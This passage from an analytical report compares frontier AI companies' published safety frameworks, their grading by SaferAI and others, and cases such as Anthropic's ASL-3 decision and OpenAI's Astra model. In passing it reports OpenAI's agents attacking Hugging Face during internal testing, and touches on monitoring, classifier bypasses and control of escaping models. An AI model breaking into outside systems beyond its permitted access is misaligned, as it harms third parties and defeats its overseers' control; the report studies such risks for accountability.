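Some of these differences come from the lists' purposes. METR describes common practice, so it doesn't necessarily oppose a numerical limit just because its list omits one. Alaga and colleagues mention numerical limits as a possible addition and describe pauses as a usual part of a framework, but they deliberately leave open which promises a company should make. A grader could mark a company down for not committing to pause but wouldn't have to, so a good grade doesn't prove that the company has made that commitment.

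Campos and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum disagree about numerical limits. The Forum calls capability thresholds current best practice and says companies may also use estimates of likelihood or severity "as appropriate". Its members would benefit from that freedom, since a company can't exceed a limit it hasn't stated. But nobody can yet reliably estimate a model's annual risk, and a figure such as 1% could make a guess look like a measurement. Still, Campos and colleagues are right that a company accepts some risk whether or not it publishes a number.

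A reasonable compromise would be to require companies to give numbers now for tests and safeguards, which outsiders can check, and to publish the annual risk as a range with its assumptions. If a company's honest range were 0.1% to 10%, the public would learn that the company was very uncertain about the risk.

METR usefully distinguishes between pausing a model's release and pausing its development. In December 2025, it found that five of the twelve companies had a condition for halting only one of these. Amazon, Naver and xAI had a condition for halting release, and Magic and NVIDIA had one for halting development. A company that promises only to hold back a release can keep training the model and using it internally. This can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The Forum mentions restricting both development and public release in its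 text, but in its summary table it asks for a commitment to pause one or the other.

Competition makes promises to pause development harder to keep. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites the Forum's concern that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its rivals continue with weaker safeguards. Some companies have therefore tied their limits to what others do. Meta's 2025 threshold for stopping development, for example, applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Once one developer has released a dangerous model, the next can argue that its own adds little extra risk. Standards can then fall across the industry without any developer breaking a promise.

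The concern is still real, since a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. A company that wants an exception for this could write it as precisely as the rest of the clause, specifying which test score a rival's model must have reached and what evidence it needs that the rival's safeguards are weaker. It could also promise to announce when it uses the exception.

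## How detailed published frameworks are, and the argument over detail

No company has published a framework that comes close to meeting the standard Campos and colleagues proposed. Researchers at SaferAI graded twelve frameworks against it in December 2025 and later revised the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave Anthropic the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%.

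### How SaferAI graded the frameworks

Scoring twelve companies on 65 criteria took 780 separate judgements. Scores could range from 0%, for a subject the framework never mentions, to 100%, for the best possible treatment. One criterion asks whether a company describes the most risk it will accept for each kind of danger. Meta got 75% because it listed the catastrophic outcomes it aims to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the term.

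The criteria have different weights, but the four groups they fall into count equally towards the total. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than an optional one ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked every score for consistency.

| Company | Governance | Reducing risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
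| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
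| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best practice of all twelve combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The last row shows what a company would score if it adopted the best of the twelve companies' passages on each criterion. That score, 54%, is three times the median. (The study's summary gives 51% because it uses a lower figure for analysing risks than the detailed results do.)

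Companies have the most to gain in governance, where they can borrow practices from banks and airlines. G42, for example, promises an annual outside audit, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. Companies have less to copy for risk analysis, perhaps because nobody has yet developed good methods for AI.

The 54% may make copying look easier than it is. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best passage came from a company other than the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues note that such companies may feel less pressure to keep their promises. A promise to halt development is easy to make if a company's models are unlikely to become dangerous enough to trigger it.

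### Promises that are hard to break

The companies scored lowest on looking for risks that nobody has listed yet, with nine at 0% and the other three at 10% or less. OpenAI had done better in an early version of its framework, which promised a dedicated programme for finding new categories of risk. Protection against models that escape human control was also weak, with a median score of 6%. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" to the most capable such models, but that statement leaves out what it will do if the research fails.

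All twelve companies scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Evaluators therefore have to negotiate this promise in each contract, and the companies' broad redaction rights suggest that doing so can be difficult.

Even where the frameworks cover a subject, they often do not require the company to act. Most of them use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". The word "may" makes the shutdown optional, and even if xAI changed it to "will", the company would still decide which risks were unjustifiable.

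Companies also promise to develop a safeguard later without saying what it will be. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists "potential safeguards" for highly capable models. A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework generally doesn't state how certain OpenAI must be that these safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

The word "may" weakens a promise when it replaces a stated minimum. But if Fellside promises to test Tarn every three months and adds that it may test more often, readers still know the minimum.

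### How far to trust the scores

SaferAI chose a demanding benchmark, based on methods that aviation and nuclear power developed over decades, to measure how far AI companies still have to go. Anthropic's 34% therefore doesn't mean that the company manages a third of its risks, or that it is careless by the standards of a young industry.

The scores also depend on judgement. According to the study, no company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Yet METR reports that xAI limited its models to answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. SaferAI may have read this as a measure of something else, but another grader might well have given xAI credit for it. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check for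 favouritism.

A more basic limit is that the researchers graded only the frameworks. A company therefore scores well if it publishes excellent promises and ignores them, and badly if it has strong internal practices but a short framework. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework is more explicit. AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence about AI companies, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

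SaferAI also checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good. A company could earn a high mark for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model. The scores are good evidence of how much the companies had put in writing by late 2025, but weak evidence of which company was safest.

### What companies have rewritten since

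The five leading developers, and possibly others, have published new or fuller documents since SaferAI graded them, so their scores no longer apply to their current promises.

| Company | Version SaferAI graded | Main changes since |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 (May 2025) | A separate framework for legal compliance in December 2025; version 3 in February 2026, without the promise to pause unilaterally |
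| Google DeepMind | 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 in April 2026, with earlier thresholds and stronger security |
| OpenAI | 2 (April 2025) | A separate framework for legal compliance in May 2026; a rewrite of the main framework announced in August; new internal reviews described in November |
| Meta and xAI | 2025 versions | New and fuller frameworks, which the Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026 |

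Google's new version is the easiest to compare with its predecessor. In the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the GovAI team welcomes "tracked capability levels", which require Google to assess and reduce a risk before it becomes severe. The reviewer also approves of new precautions against dishonest employees, including background checks for staff with sensitive access.

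But the new thresholds are still vaguely worded. One applies when a model could cause "significant" harm with weapons such as pathogens, while the existing one applies when it could cause "severe" harm. The reviewer complains that Google doesn't explain the difference. The new governance section also doesn't specify who can block a release. Google would probably score higher on security but still face most of the same criticism for vagueness.

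OpenAI's changes are harder to follow because it has spread them over several documents. SaferAI graded OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and Europe, and said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. The *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the threshold in the *Frontier Governance Framework* is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

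In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added requirements that neither framework had spelled out. A model now has to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access. These rules are firm and important, but they are in a blog post. The post also contains a familiar loophole, since OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group. A reader who wants to know what OpenAI has promised must now read all three documents and work out which one takes priority.

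### What outsiders gain from detail

Stelling and colleagues distinguish two purposes for a framework. A company can use it to develop its own methods, and flexible wording does little harm there. Outsiders can use it to hold the company to account, but for that they need promises they can check. The researchers found that current frameworks suit the first purpose better.

If a framework is detailed enough, outsiders can predict what the company will do. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for AI that improves itself included making advances as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. Someone who follows OpenAI's releases can estimate how far away that is. Google DeepMind's threshold at the time was "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates, which gives outsiders much less information for such an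 estimate.

Detail also gives evaluators a standard to apply. METR could dispute Anthropic's account of its research speed-up because the company had published a specific threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress. If the threshold had been "substantial acceleration", METR would have had little basis for disputing the account.

Detailed frameworks also let outsiders see what a company later removes. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that could review its safety decisions, while version 3.0 referred only to an "appropriate governance function". The earlier version also listed the evidence Google would monitor after a release, such as attempts at misuse, but the later one mentioned only "post-market monitoring". In the company's announcement, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) called version 3.0 its "most comprehensive approach yet", and it did cover more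 kinds of risk.

xAI made similar changes during 2025. Its February draft promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, while the August version allowed it to decide whether to. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main framework, Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, could quote the old danger level, a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Readers could then judge OpenAI's argument that this risk belonged elsewhere. A company that never writes anything specific can lower its standards without changing a word.

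Detailed frameworks also make companies easier to compare. Naver aims to test its models every three months and Microsoft at least every six months, but seven of the twelve companies said almost nothing about how often they test. A customer or regulator can ask those seven why they can't do the same, which makes it harder for them to claim that a fixed schedule is impractical.

### Specific promises can bring lawsuits and fines

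Comparisons between frameworks also give companies a reason to publish less detail. A developer that publishes a specific number may face criticism whenever it misses or changes that number, while a competitor with a vaguer framework avoids it. The law can add to the risk of being specific. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

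Suppose Fellside promises to test a filter with 3,000 requests but, because of a computer failure, tests it with only 2,900 before releasing Tarn. It has broken its promise, even if the filter works. A competitor that promised "appropriate testing" could run 50 requests and still argue that it had complied. Fellside's lawyers would therefore have good reason to recommend vaguer wording, like the competitor's.

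Stelling and colleagues reply that legal exposure is part of the accountability a framework should provide. This is a fair answer to a company that wants credit for unenforceable promises, but legal exposure still gives companies an incentive to promise less.

Conditional commitments can reduce the problem. Fellside could promise 3,000 requests and add that, if it completes fewer, it will limit Tarn to a small group of customers until it finishes. The computer failure would then trigger that limit instead of putting Fellside in violation. Regulators could also treat small errors leniently if a company reports and corrects them quickly. But a company would still be safer making no specific promise, unless the law set a minimum level of detail.

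It is uncertain how much legal risk has influenced the wording. xAI and Google DeepMind softened promises in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, although they may have anticipated such laws. Anthropic and OpenAI later published separate frameworks for legal compliance, which the GovAI reviewer considers unnecessary. OpenAI's contains some very soft language, such as that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", but it also promises to reassess the framework at least once a year and publish reasons for important changes. Legal duties therefore seem to have produced some firm promises about procedure and loose ones about consulting outsiders.

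This objection is stronger than the others. If a law punishes companies for breaking promises but lets them choose what to promise, careful lawyers will often advise them to promise very little.

### Thresholds written early can be wrong

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how quickly a framework can go out of date. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company decided in August that its Preparedness Framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Most of the text dated from December 2023. Since then, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, and another, Astra, had possibly reached the framework's critical level for hacking.

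A company that follows outdated rules exactly can miss a danger the rules don't mention, or spend time on one that has turned out to be minor. Google DeepMind gives this as a reason for postponing some decisions. It can't always anticipate which safeguards will suit future models, so it may choose them only once a model reaches a threshold.

But vague rules would not have prevented OpenAI's mistake. Its new monitoring was not running on the model that attacked Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Staff who underestimate a model will also underestimate how much monitoring is "appropriate". A fixed rule to monitor every model that can use tools might have caught the attack, and OpenAI has since adopted roughly that rule for internal use of its frontier models.

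Companies can correct specific rules if they show their reasons. Under version 3.1 of Google's framework, for example, the company may change an early warning level after a model reaches it, if staff judge that the model is still far from dangerous. The change could correct an overcautious test, or it could be a way to keep a product on schedule. A log of the old level, the new level and the evidence would help outsiders tell which.

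OpenAI promises to publish such a log for its legal framework within 30 days of an important update. This is better than publishing nothing, but the company could still change a rule on Monday, release a model under the new rule on Tuesday, and explain the change four weeks later. A developer should publish the change and its reasons before it releases any model that depends on them. In an emergency, it could tighten a rule at once and explain afterwards, since the delay would then do the public much less harm.

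A company can also say in advance what evidence would make it change a threshold. Fellside might promise to raise its limit of 10 percentage points only if a second, larger study supports the change and outside biologists agree. With rules like these, companies can handle the risk of early mistakes by revising their numbers often, so that risk is a poor reason to leave the numbers out.

### Details that help attackers and competitors

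Frameworks raise the same secrecy problem as test results. If Fellside published the phrases that trigger its filter, for example, criminals would know which ones to avoid. Competitors might also learn how Fellside trains its models.

Most of the detail outsiders need is much less sensitive. Amazon, for example, names the encryption standards it uses to protect its models, and it got SaferAI's highest score for describing security. The standards are public and designed to work even if an attacker knows which one a company uses. OpenAI has announced that its new monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity and adds about 20% to the computing it needs. An attacker might learn roughly how long they have, but not how to avoid detection. After an incident, outsiders can ask whether the alert came within 30 minutes.

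Companies can protect the remaining secrets by writing two versions of a framework, one for the public and a full one for regulators. OpenAI already does something like this in Europe, where its Frontier Governance Framework is the public summary of a framework it prepares under the EU code of practice. A good public version would keep the thresholds, the deadlines, the required results and the names of the people who decide. The full version could add the test questions and the rules for detecting misuse.

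Publishing a redacted version and giving a regulator the full text works only as well as the choice of what to remove, so it matters who makes that choice. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so a company may well define "sensitive" more broadly than readers would like. The public version should mark each redaction and give a general reason for it. A regulator with the full text could then tell the company to restore anything it removed only to avoid embarrassment.

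The objection therefore applies to a small set of details, mainly test questions, weaknesses and the inner workings of safeguards, but it doesn't justify hiding thresholds or deadlines.

### Paperwork in place of safety

A company can follow every step of a detailed plan and file every report on time without making anything safer. Public grades can make this worse if they reward companies for adding passages that graders look for. SaferAI's method is vulnerable to this problem because it checks whether a process exists, not how well it works.

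Length alone does little to make a framework useful. Amazon describes its security systems in nearly three pages, but readers can't learn from a list of encryption standards whether an employee could copy a model onto a laptop.

Companies can limit the paperwork by making promises about results, such as "Fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests will get a useful answer in tests by an outside team." If the tests are hard enough, a company can keep that promise only with a filter that works. A promise of about the same length, "We will hold a quarterly review of our filter," is easy to keep by holding a meeting. The outside team has to be free to choose new requests, or the company may train the filter on the old ones.

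Even then, somebody has to judge whether the chosen result has much to do with real danger, however the framework is worded. The objection therefore remains a reason not to treat a detailed document as proof of safety. An outside evaluator still has to examine the model, the company's records and the people who keep them.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Several companies' frameworks include exceptions that apply when a rival is less careful. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model it rated a "critical risk" if a competitor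 already had a similar one on the market.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a comparable clause, but under it the company would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. The company reasons that if those models are equally capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk.

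The reasoning is often correct for a single release. Fellside's risk calculation uses invented figures, in which criminals make 50 serious attempts a year and each unblocked attempt has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. If a competitor's safeguards block only 90% of attempts and every criminal uses that competitor's model, the annual risk is about 10%. Fellside could then let its own safeguards drop from blocking 99% of attempts to 90% without noticeably raising that risk.

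Now suppose the competitor improves its safeguards to 99%. Criminals switch to Tarn, and the annual risk is still about 10%. The competitor's improvement has not made the public safer, and the competitor can use Fellside's weak safeguards as a reason to relax its own again. Both companies have to improve to bring the risk back to 1%, so each can truthfully say that acting alone would achieve little.

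OpenAI's condition that its safeguards remain "more protective" than the competitor's slows this decline but does not stop it. A company could meet the condition by stopping 91% of attempts when its competitor stops 90%. It would help more to have the exception expire, perhaps 60 days after the competitor fixes its safeguards, and to require the company to then restore its original standard.

The same reasoning is much weaker for the theft of model weights. Google DeepMind may consider its security adequate if it matches the security of similar models elsewhere, but a competitor's poor security doesn't make Google's model less valuable to a thief. If two companies each run an independent 10% risk of theft in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least one of the models is 19%. A company can reasonably argue that its own weights matter less once someone has stolen or published an equally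 capable model, but not merely because a rival has poor security.

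## Whether publishing a framework changes what a company does

A company could publish a precise framework and still behave as it would have without one. People who disagree about whether frameworks work are often thinking of different effects. Publication might lead a company to disclose more, keep its published promises, act more safely than it otherwise would, or cause less harm.

| Effect | What it would look like at Fellside | How to show it |
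|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Fellside publishes study results that it used to keep private | Compare its documents over time |
| Compliance | It installs the filter it promised within 60 days | Compare the promise with what the company did |
| Safer conduct | It installs a filter that it would have skipped without the framework | Estimate what it would have done otherwise |
| Less harm | Fewer people get help making a pathogen from Tarn or any other model | Count the harm, or a good stand-in for it |

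One effect can occur without the others. If Fellside promises only what it already does, it can comply fully with its framework without becoming safer. If it adds a filter it would otherwise have skipped, criminals may switch to a competitor's model and do as much harm as before.

Disclosure is the easiest effect to find. More than half of the frameworks counted in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) date from 2025, the year after the Seoul summit. The summit probably prompted some of them, although governments were also preparing laws then. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that eight of the twenty signatories had still not kept their promise to publish a framework.

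### Promises to the White House

The most thorough check on whether AI companies keep public promises covers an earlier set, the eight voluntary commitments that fifteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report faults, and label audio and images made by AI. The commitments were shorter and vaguer than most safety frameworks, but like the frameworks, they were public and carried no penalty for breaking them.

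Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, a company got a point for "empowering" its trust and safety team if its documents identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or real authority. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements, and settled the rest with their colleagues. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

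OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Anthropic got 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had had at least 15 months. The average was 53%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of them scored zero, including Meta and NVIDIA. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none got all three points. The highest possible average would then be about 21%.)

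A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company protected its weights, though it may have done so. The companies had never promised to publish their security measures, and some may have kept them secret to avoid helping thieves. The commitment also made little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models.

High scores can mislead too. The average for labelling AI-made audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that make neither got the points automatically. Among the eight companies that make them, the average was 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

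The study therefore measures what companies disclosed, and it measures compliance only where a published document proves that a company did what it promised. It can't show whether signing made the companies' conduct safer, because nobody recorded what they were doing beforehand. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment after six months, partly to clarify whether they did anything they would not have done without it.

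A year later, eight of 13 companies in a separate study described how they prevent theft of model weights. The researchers attribute some of those descriptions to their own requests for information, so the companies may have had the same defences before they described them.

### Three editions of the Transparency Index

That separate study was the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere have published three times. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The index lists 100 kinds of information, from the source of a company's training data to its risk thresholds, and gives the company one point for each kind it discloses. Two of the researchers also worked on the White House study.

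| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies wrote reports, in which they could disclose new facts |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies wrote reports; the researchers searched for information on the other six |

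Transparency seems to have risen by 21 points and then fallen by 17, but the researchers changed their method both times.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept the 100 indicators from 2023 but let companies supply information they had never published. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies did so on almost 17 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the rise in scores. Some of this information described existing practice, such as several companies' statements that they used no human labour to create training data. The 2024 edition is therefore good evidence that companies will disclose more when outsiders ask and publish a ranking, but it doesn't show that they changed anything else.

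The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and 55 were new. The researchers also made some indicators stricter. A company could previously get a point for saying only that its model could generate text, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

The set of companies in the index also changed. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney joined in 2025 and averaged 21.5 points. Without them, the overall average would have been about 49 instead of 41, and the fall would have been roughly half as large.

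Participation also dropped. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to write a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, so lower participation could reduce the average score even if companies disclosed as much as before on their own websites.

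Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, but the indicators also became stricter, so it is impossible to say how much of each drop came from disclosing less. IBM and Writer increased their scores even so. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still relies on the 2025 results, and no 2026 edition of the transparency index seems to have come out by early December.

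The index is an even weaker guide to safety than to openness. IBM got 95 points, the highest score in any edition, without having published a safety framework. It earned points for disclosing facts such as the cost of training its model. Wan and colleagues found that seven of the 13 companies disclosed risk thresholds. Only four tested their main model's risks before release and published the results at release, and only three published tests of how well their safeguards worked. More companies disclosed thresholds than published the results a reader would need to judge whether a model had crossed them.

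### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

To tell whether a framework changes what a company does, we need cases in which following it was a burden. Anthropic faced such a case in May 2025, when it released two models under different levels of protection.

Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The policy also required them if Anthropic had not yet established that a model was far enough below that threshold.

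Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company decided to apply its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was below the threshold but had improved on harmless tasks that stood in for weapons work. Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold, so it decided to have the ASL-3 protections ready for its next most advanced model, even if it hadn't established that the model needed them. That model, Opus 4, did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7, including on tests of acquiring a virus. Some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic still couldn't tell whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary protections, ASL-2.

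The stronger safeguards placed a substantial burden on Anthropic. The company added AI classifiers that check conversations in real time and block dangerous help, at first only with biological weapons. These classifiers need extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For example, two people have to authorise access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave its secure systems. Because the weights are very large files, this limit means a thief would need a long time to copy them out and might set off an alarm.

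Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 at the same time, under the same laws and with the same competitors and customers. Those shared conditions can't easily explain why only Opus 4 got stronger safeguards. The test results and the framework's threshold can explain the difference, which is strong evidence that Anthropic complied with its framework.

The evidence that a framework makes a company act more safely is weaker but still fairly good. Anthropic started preparing before it had a model that clearly needed the safeguards, and it already had a written list of what it would have to build. If its staff had first needed to agree on the safeguards, it would probably have had less ready in May 2025. Even without a framework, though, Anthropic might have protected its most capable model more carefully, since a biological attack planned with Claude would be disastrous for its business.

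Nobody knows whether Anthropic's decision to strengthen Opus 4's protections reduced harm, because nobody can count the attacks that people might have carried out with a less protected model. In testing, outsiders found a few potentially effective ways past the classifiers, and Anthropic says it found effective remedies. Almost all public information about the decision comes from Anthropic.

The same release shows how a company can change a promise before it becomes inconvenient. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a freelance journalist pointed out that the company released Opus 4 without fully doing so. Its policy contained general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed tests for warning signs that it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy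 was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It had recorded the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but not in the main list of changes.

On paper, Anthropic followed the rules in force that day, but a reader who remembered the 2023 promise would have expected more. Whether a company complies with its framework can therefore depend on which version we use, and checking only against the latest version will miss promises the company has removed.

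### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI made a similar decision in 2026 about a model's ability to hack. Its 2025 framework required safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and also during development for one at the Critical level.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work on the model that was not done under stricter controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model in this area, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. According to Axios, OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking ability. The version for ordinary users refuses advanced hacking requests.

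These steps follow the framework closely. OpenAI acted while it was still unsure, controlled the model during development and then limited what most people could do with it. That is good evidence of compliance, although OpenAI itself judged its safeguards strong enough for a release two days after the designation.

It is much harder to say that the framework caused the restrictions. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and any company in that position would have had strong reasons to restrict a more capable model. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. No second model came out at the same time under weaker protection, as Sonnet 4 did, so we have nothing to compare Astra with. If internal records showed that managers had approved a wider release, then withdrew approval when the safety team reported a Critical result, the framework would deserve much of the credit.

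### A late report and a withdrawn pledge

Other companies' conduct, and some of Anthropic's, suggests that publishing a framework does not necessarily change what a company does. Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024, but after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 it took weeks to publish a safety report. The journalist who criticised Anthropic found the first version of that report light on details. Google had also promised the White House that it would report publicly on its models' abilities and safety. Its 77% in the White House study doesn't reflect the delay, because the researchers stopped collecting evidence in December 2024.

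Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came late, and for weeks customers used the model while outsiders could not check Google's reasons for thinking it was safe. The delay was a failure of disclosure, but it doesn't show that Google skipped its tests or released a dangerous model.

Anthropic's change in February 2026 was more serious because it weakened a promise about conduct. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February. According to Transformer, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

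Semafor reported that Anthropic made the change to avoid slowing its development. The argument for such a condition is that a pause achieves little if rivals keep developing, and that the company that pauses loses influence over how the industry uses the technology. A company with a clear lead can pause for a few months without losing that influence.

Transformer's headline was "The end of voluntary pauses". Critics had expected something like this. In 2024, a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company told the journalist that voluntary promises would work only for a time, and that competition would take over as AI approached human ability. A pledge to pause matters most in a close race, when a company is most tempted to take risks. The condition in the new version of Anthropic's framework removes the pledge in that situation. Whether this makes the public less safe depends on what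 competitors would do if Anthropic stopped. The pledge was valuable if some of them would slow down too, but if they would all continue, it may have achieved little beyond delaying Anthropic.

Anthropic's removal of the pledge suggests that the company thought the pledge might force it to stop. A company has little reason to remove a promise that requires nothing of it, because such a promise is easy to keep and removing it brings bad publicity. The removal also shows how easily a company can escape a voluntary promise once it expects the promise to be burdensome.

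Version 3.0 added to what Anthropic publishes because it relies on risk reports and roadmaps for future safety work. Having the August 2026 risk report to examine helped METR show that the report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The new version probably increased disclosure while reducing what Anthropic had promised to do.

### Why cause is hard to show

Companies with frameworks could turn out to be safer than companies without them even if frameworks had no effect, because companies that already intend to be careful are more likely to publish one.

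Imagine ten careful developers and ten careless ones. Nine in ten careful developers would let outsiders test their models, compared with three in ten careless ones, whether or not they had a framework. Eight of the careful developers publish a framework, but only two of the careless ones do. We would then expect the following:

- with a framework: (8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.3) / 10 = 78% allow outside tests
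- without one: (2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.3) / 10 = 42% allow outside tests

The gap is 36 percentage points, and frameworks caused none of it.

In the White House study, the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum scored 74% on average, and the other ten scored 41%. Joining the Forum might make a company more careful, but companies that already took safety seriously may have been keener to join. The first seven companies to sign the commitments averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already a better fit for the early signatories' businesses.

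Following one company over time would avoid comparing different companies, but other things change too. Between early 2025 and late 2026, the European code and California's SB 53 arrived, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and models became much better at hacking. Business customers may also have asked harder questions about security. If Fellside strengthened its safeguards during those months, its framework would be one of several possible reasons.

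Sometimes a company makes a decision before it writes the framework. Fellside's engineers might build a filter in March, and its policy team might then promise one in the June framework. An outsider who compared the promise with the product would see that they matched and might wrongly conclude that the framework led to the filter.

Vague wording also makes it hard to tell whether a company kept its promises, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes. Public documents rarely include a company's reasons for acting, which is one reason the Belfer Center study could trace so few responses to outside findings.

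### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurants

Researchers have faced the same problem with restaurant hygiene grades, a much simpler kind of disclosure. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a card with their hygiene grade, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but restaurants had not posted the results in their windows.

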